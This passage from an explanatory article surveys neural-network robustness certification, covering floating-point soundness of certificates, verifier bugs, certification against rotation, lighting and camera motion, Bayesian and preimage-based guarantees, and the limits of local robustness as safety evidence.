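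*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) is the test most relevant to the Oxford methods because it examines the plain Lipschitz certificate. The certifier used exact arithmetic and was formally proved correct, so only rounding in the network could cause a failure. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at L2 radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search of 8-bit images found no false certificates at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

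Murray then altered the networks' weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 MNIST images, and the search proved 24 of those certificates false. On CIFAR-10 it proved 370 certificates false, or 7.9 per cent of them. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who trained the network themselves and wants a radius of ordinary size, but a serious one if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

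Szász and colleagues showed that such a supplier could build networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One of their networks classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at another. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the networks are harmless when computed exactly.

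Subtracting a little from the radius doesn't reliably fix the problem, as Jin and colleagues could still find adversarial examples after subtracting 0.1. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper value for every result and always rounds the lower value down and the upper value up. This makes the verifier's own calculations safe.

Rounding in the network needs a separate allowance. A larger Lipschitz constant can't provide it, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close together two images are. Murray instead calculates a limit E on how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere in the region, and certifies a radius r only if

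margin > H · r + E

If E were 0.01 for the handwritten 7, the radius would fall from 0.0225 to just under 0.02225. In Murray's tests, the allowance reduced the share of images certified from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent on MNIST and from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors against a more precise run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95 per cent. The check takes milliseconds per image.

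Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that a final rounding can remove any numerical error. If the set of changes is very small, a user can avoid the problem by running the deployed network on every image, as long as the machine always calculates in the same way. Trying every grey level in each pixel of a digit, one pixel at a time, takes about 200,000 runs.

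A verifier can also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, although that count includes missing counterexamples. The organisers also stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, since these could contradict a correct proof. They eventually want every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that others can check without trusting the verifier.

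### Rotation, lighting and weather

Shifting a digit sideways leaves it readable but can be a large change in every norm. If a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall moves two pixels sideways, 80 pixels change completely, so the distance is 80 in L0 and L1, 8.9 in L2, and 1 in L-infinity. Enlarging the L-infinity ball to include the shifted image doesn't help, because a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

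A better way is to describe the change by its own parameters. If a picture may rotate by up to five degrees either way, the only unknown is the angle, which determines every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness* how an earlier tool, DeepG, turns this range of angles into a region that an ordinary verifier can use. For each pixel, the tool samples several angles and fits a straight line that lies on or below the pixel's values at those angles. It then lowers the line so that it also stays on or below the values at the angles in between. Suppose the gap between the pixel's value and the line changes by at most 0.2 per degree, and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart. No angle is then more than 0.05 degrees from a sample, so lowering the line by 0.01 is enough. A second line bounds the pixel's value from above.

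DeepGO uses much the same argument to bound a network's output. The argument works better here because there is only one unknown, and the tool can derive a valid Lipschitz constant from the formula for rotation.

Some earlier methods encoded the rotation as extra operations in front of the network and bounded each one separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that this often gives loose or uninformative bounds. Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG, which keeps DeepG's approach but replaces its repeated searches with formulas suited to a graphics processor, making it up to 526 times faster. It handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. The team reports significant results on TinyImageNet, a set of small colour photographs, for networks not specially trained to withstand these changes.

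Simple lighting changes also have few parameters. If contrast is a and brightness is b, each pixel x becomes ax + b, clipped to the range from black to white. A verifier can treat this formula as an extra first layer and let only a and b vary. DeepGO could handle these two inputs easily if it had a proven Lipschitz constant. Shadows and reflections are harder because their effect varies across the image.

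*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) certifies networks against camera movement. A homography is the formula that relates two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. The method bounds each pixel's value as the camera turns or moves, using the same kind of Lipschitz argument as DeepG. It is up to 89 per cent faster than its predecessor, with bounds up to 7 per cent tighter. It exposed systematic weaknesses in networks from the verification competition and in a runway classifier. It assumes that the object is flat, nothing blocks the view and the lens distortion is known.

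The size of the movement matters as much as its type. In MetaRoom, the competition's indoor-object benchmark, typical camera movements are a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a camera on a moving robot will shake.

None of these methods covers weather. Durand and colleagues list snow and lens flare among the more complex changes beyond camera motion. One could train a second network to generate the altered pictures and verify both networks together, as one competition benchmark does for sheared digits. The proof would cover only the pictures the generator can produce, and someone would still have to test whether these resemble real snow.

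### What one image shows about others

A certificate for one image proves nothing by itself about images outside the certified ball. A network can be safe throughout the ball around one handwritten 7 and still misclassify another 7 after a single pixel changes.

To estimate what share of unseen images would pass at a given radius, a tester has to certify a random sample from the same source. If 950 of 1,000 sampled images pass, the true share for that source is probably between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. This estimate no longer applies if the images come from a different camera, country or season.

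Certified images can also include some that the network misclassifies. In Murray's real-arithmetic results for CIFAR-10, 46.12 per cent of test images had a certificate, but only 35.95 per cent were both certified and correctly classified. The network was therefore provably consistent, but wrong, on about a tenth of the test images.

The talk *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes her group's theoretical work on guarantees for unseen inputs. Their definition of robust learning requires a classifier, with high probability, to predict the true class of a new input and of every point within a set distance of it. This avoids assuming that the true class stays constant within that distance. They proved that no method can achieve this for any non-trivial concept if the inputs may come from any distribution. Efficient learning is possible for some simple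 concepts under restricted distributions, such as the uniform one. Such a guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the input distribution.

### Bayesian networks

In the same talk, Kwiatkowska argues that requiring no adversarial examples at all is too strict, and turns to Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over many possible sets, which gives more probability to those that fit the training data well. The network can then express uncertainty, or answer "don't know", when plausible weights disagree. Her group calls an image x safe with probability 1 − ε if

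P(some image in the region has a different label from x, given the training data) ≤ ε

Suppose a verifier proves that every network with weights in any of three disjoint sets is safe at x. If the sets have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, a network drawn from the distribution is safe at x with probability at least 0.95, so ε is at most 0.05. The other weights may be unsafe, or the verifier may have failed to prove them safe.

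This probability is over the network's weights, so "safe with probability 0.95" does not mean that the network is safe on 95 per cent of new pictures, or that 95 per cent of the altered pictures keep their label. The guarantee still covers only one image, and it depends on how well the distribution over weights represents the real uncertainty about them.

The group has certified Bayesian networks that detect pneumonia in small medical images, but Kwiatkowska says the method's scalability is limited. A more recent version focuses on the worst cases, such as the most unstable 5 per cent, because an average can hide them.

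### Working backwards from the output

Most verifiers start with a set of images and bound the outputs. *Probabilistic Verification for Neural Networks*, a course summary by Kwiatkowska (2026), mainly covers preimages, where the preimage of an output is the set of inputs that produce it. She focuses on them because bounds on the outputs can be loose.

The method uses the same linear bounds as CROWN. Suppose two pixels, p and q, may each rise by up to 0.4, and a verifier proves that the margin is at least 0.5 − p − q. This bound is −0.3 when both rise by 0.4, so an ordinary verifier can't certify the whole square of possible changes. But the label is safe wherever p + q is below 0.5, which covers about 72 per cent of the square. To find more of the safe set, the program divides the square or splits on individual ReLUs, then adds up the safe parts. An exact answer may need 2ⁿ parts for n undecided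 ReLUs, so in practice the program looks for a large safe subset.

A user can then ask whether at least a given proportion of the inputs is safe. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) points out that estimating this proportion by random sampling does not give a sound guarantee. Kwiatkowska describes using estimates to choose where to split and computing an exact volume for the final check. For ReLU networks, splitting on the ReLUs makes the method sound and complete.

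The group's published timings are for control tasks. In *PREMAP* (2024), the program took 12.1 seconds to prove that a pole-balancing network chooses the right action for 90 per cent of a set of states. It took 429 seconds to reach the same proportion for a lunar-landing task. The method suits controllers because they have few inputs, so one box can cover a wide range of situations. Unlike a certificate for one photograph, the result then applies to states nobody has tested individually.

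A guarantee that some proportion of a region is safe is more useful against random disturbances than against attackers. If a region is 99.99 per cent safe by volume, random noise will hardly ever hit an adversarial example, but an attack may still find one. Measuring by volume also treats every input as equally likely. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) lets the user give likelier inputs more weight. It also extends the method to convolutional networks and to patches on images, and adds confidence intervals for the volumes. A result that depends on a confidence interval is statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof with an exact volume.

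### Is local robustness evidence of safety?

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) presents certification as a way to guarantee individual decisions that may be critical to a system, which average accuracy can't do. A fast certifier could also check images as they arrive and refer any that fail to a person. This would help even if an attacker had already altered an image. If the attacker changed the original by no more than r, and the network gives the same label everywhere within r of the altered image, then it gives the original that label too, so the attack hasn't changed the network's decision.

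The strongest objection to relying on a certified radius is that many failures involve no small pixel change. An attacker can put a sticker on a sign, or the network can make an ordinary mistake without any attack. In both cases, the network may give the same wrong label throughout the certified ball. Raising the radius doesn't fix this, and it may make the network ignore changes that alter what the picture shows.

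Local robustness is therefore good evidence that a classifier resists one kind of tampering, but weak evidence that it is safe to use. Kwiatkowska calls certification a crucial part of safety assurance, but says its adoption is lagging as models become more complex. She prefers "semantic methods, not pixel-based perturbations", and wants verification to be part of a wider process of validation and safety assurance. In their survey, Huang and colleagues likewise treat certification as only half of trustworthiness, with explanation as the other half. An explanation can help a person see whether a stable label depends on the traffic sign or on the background.
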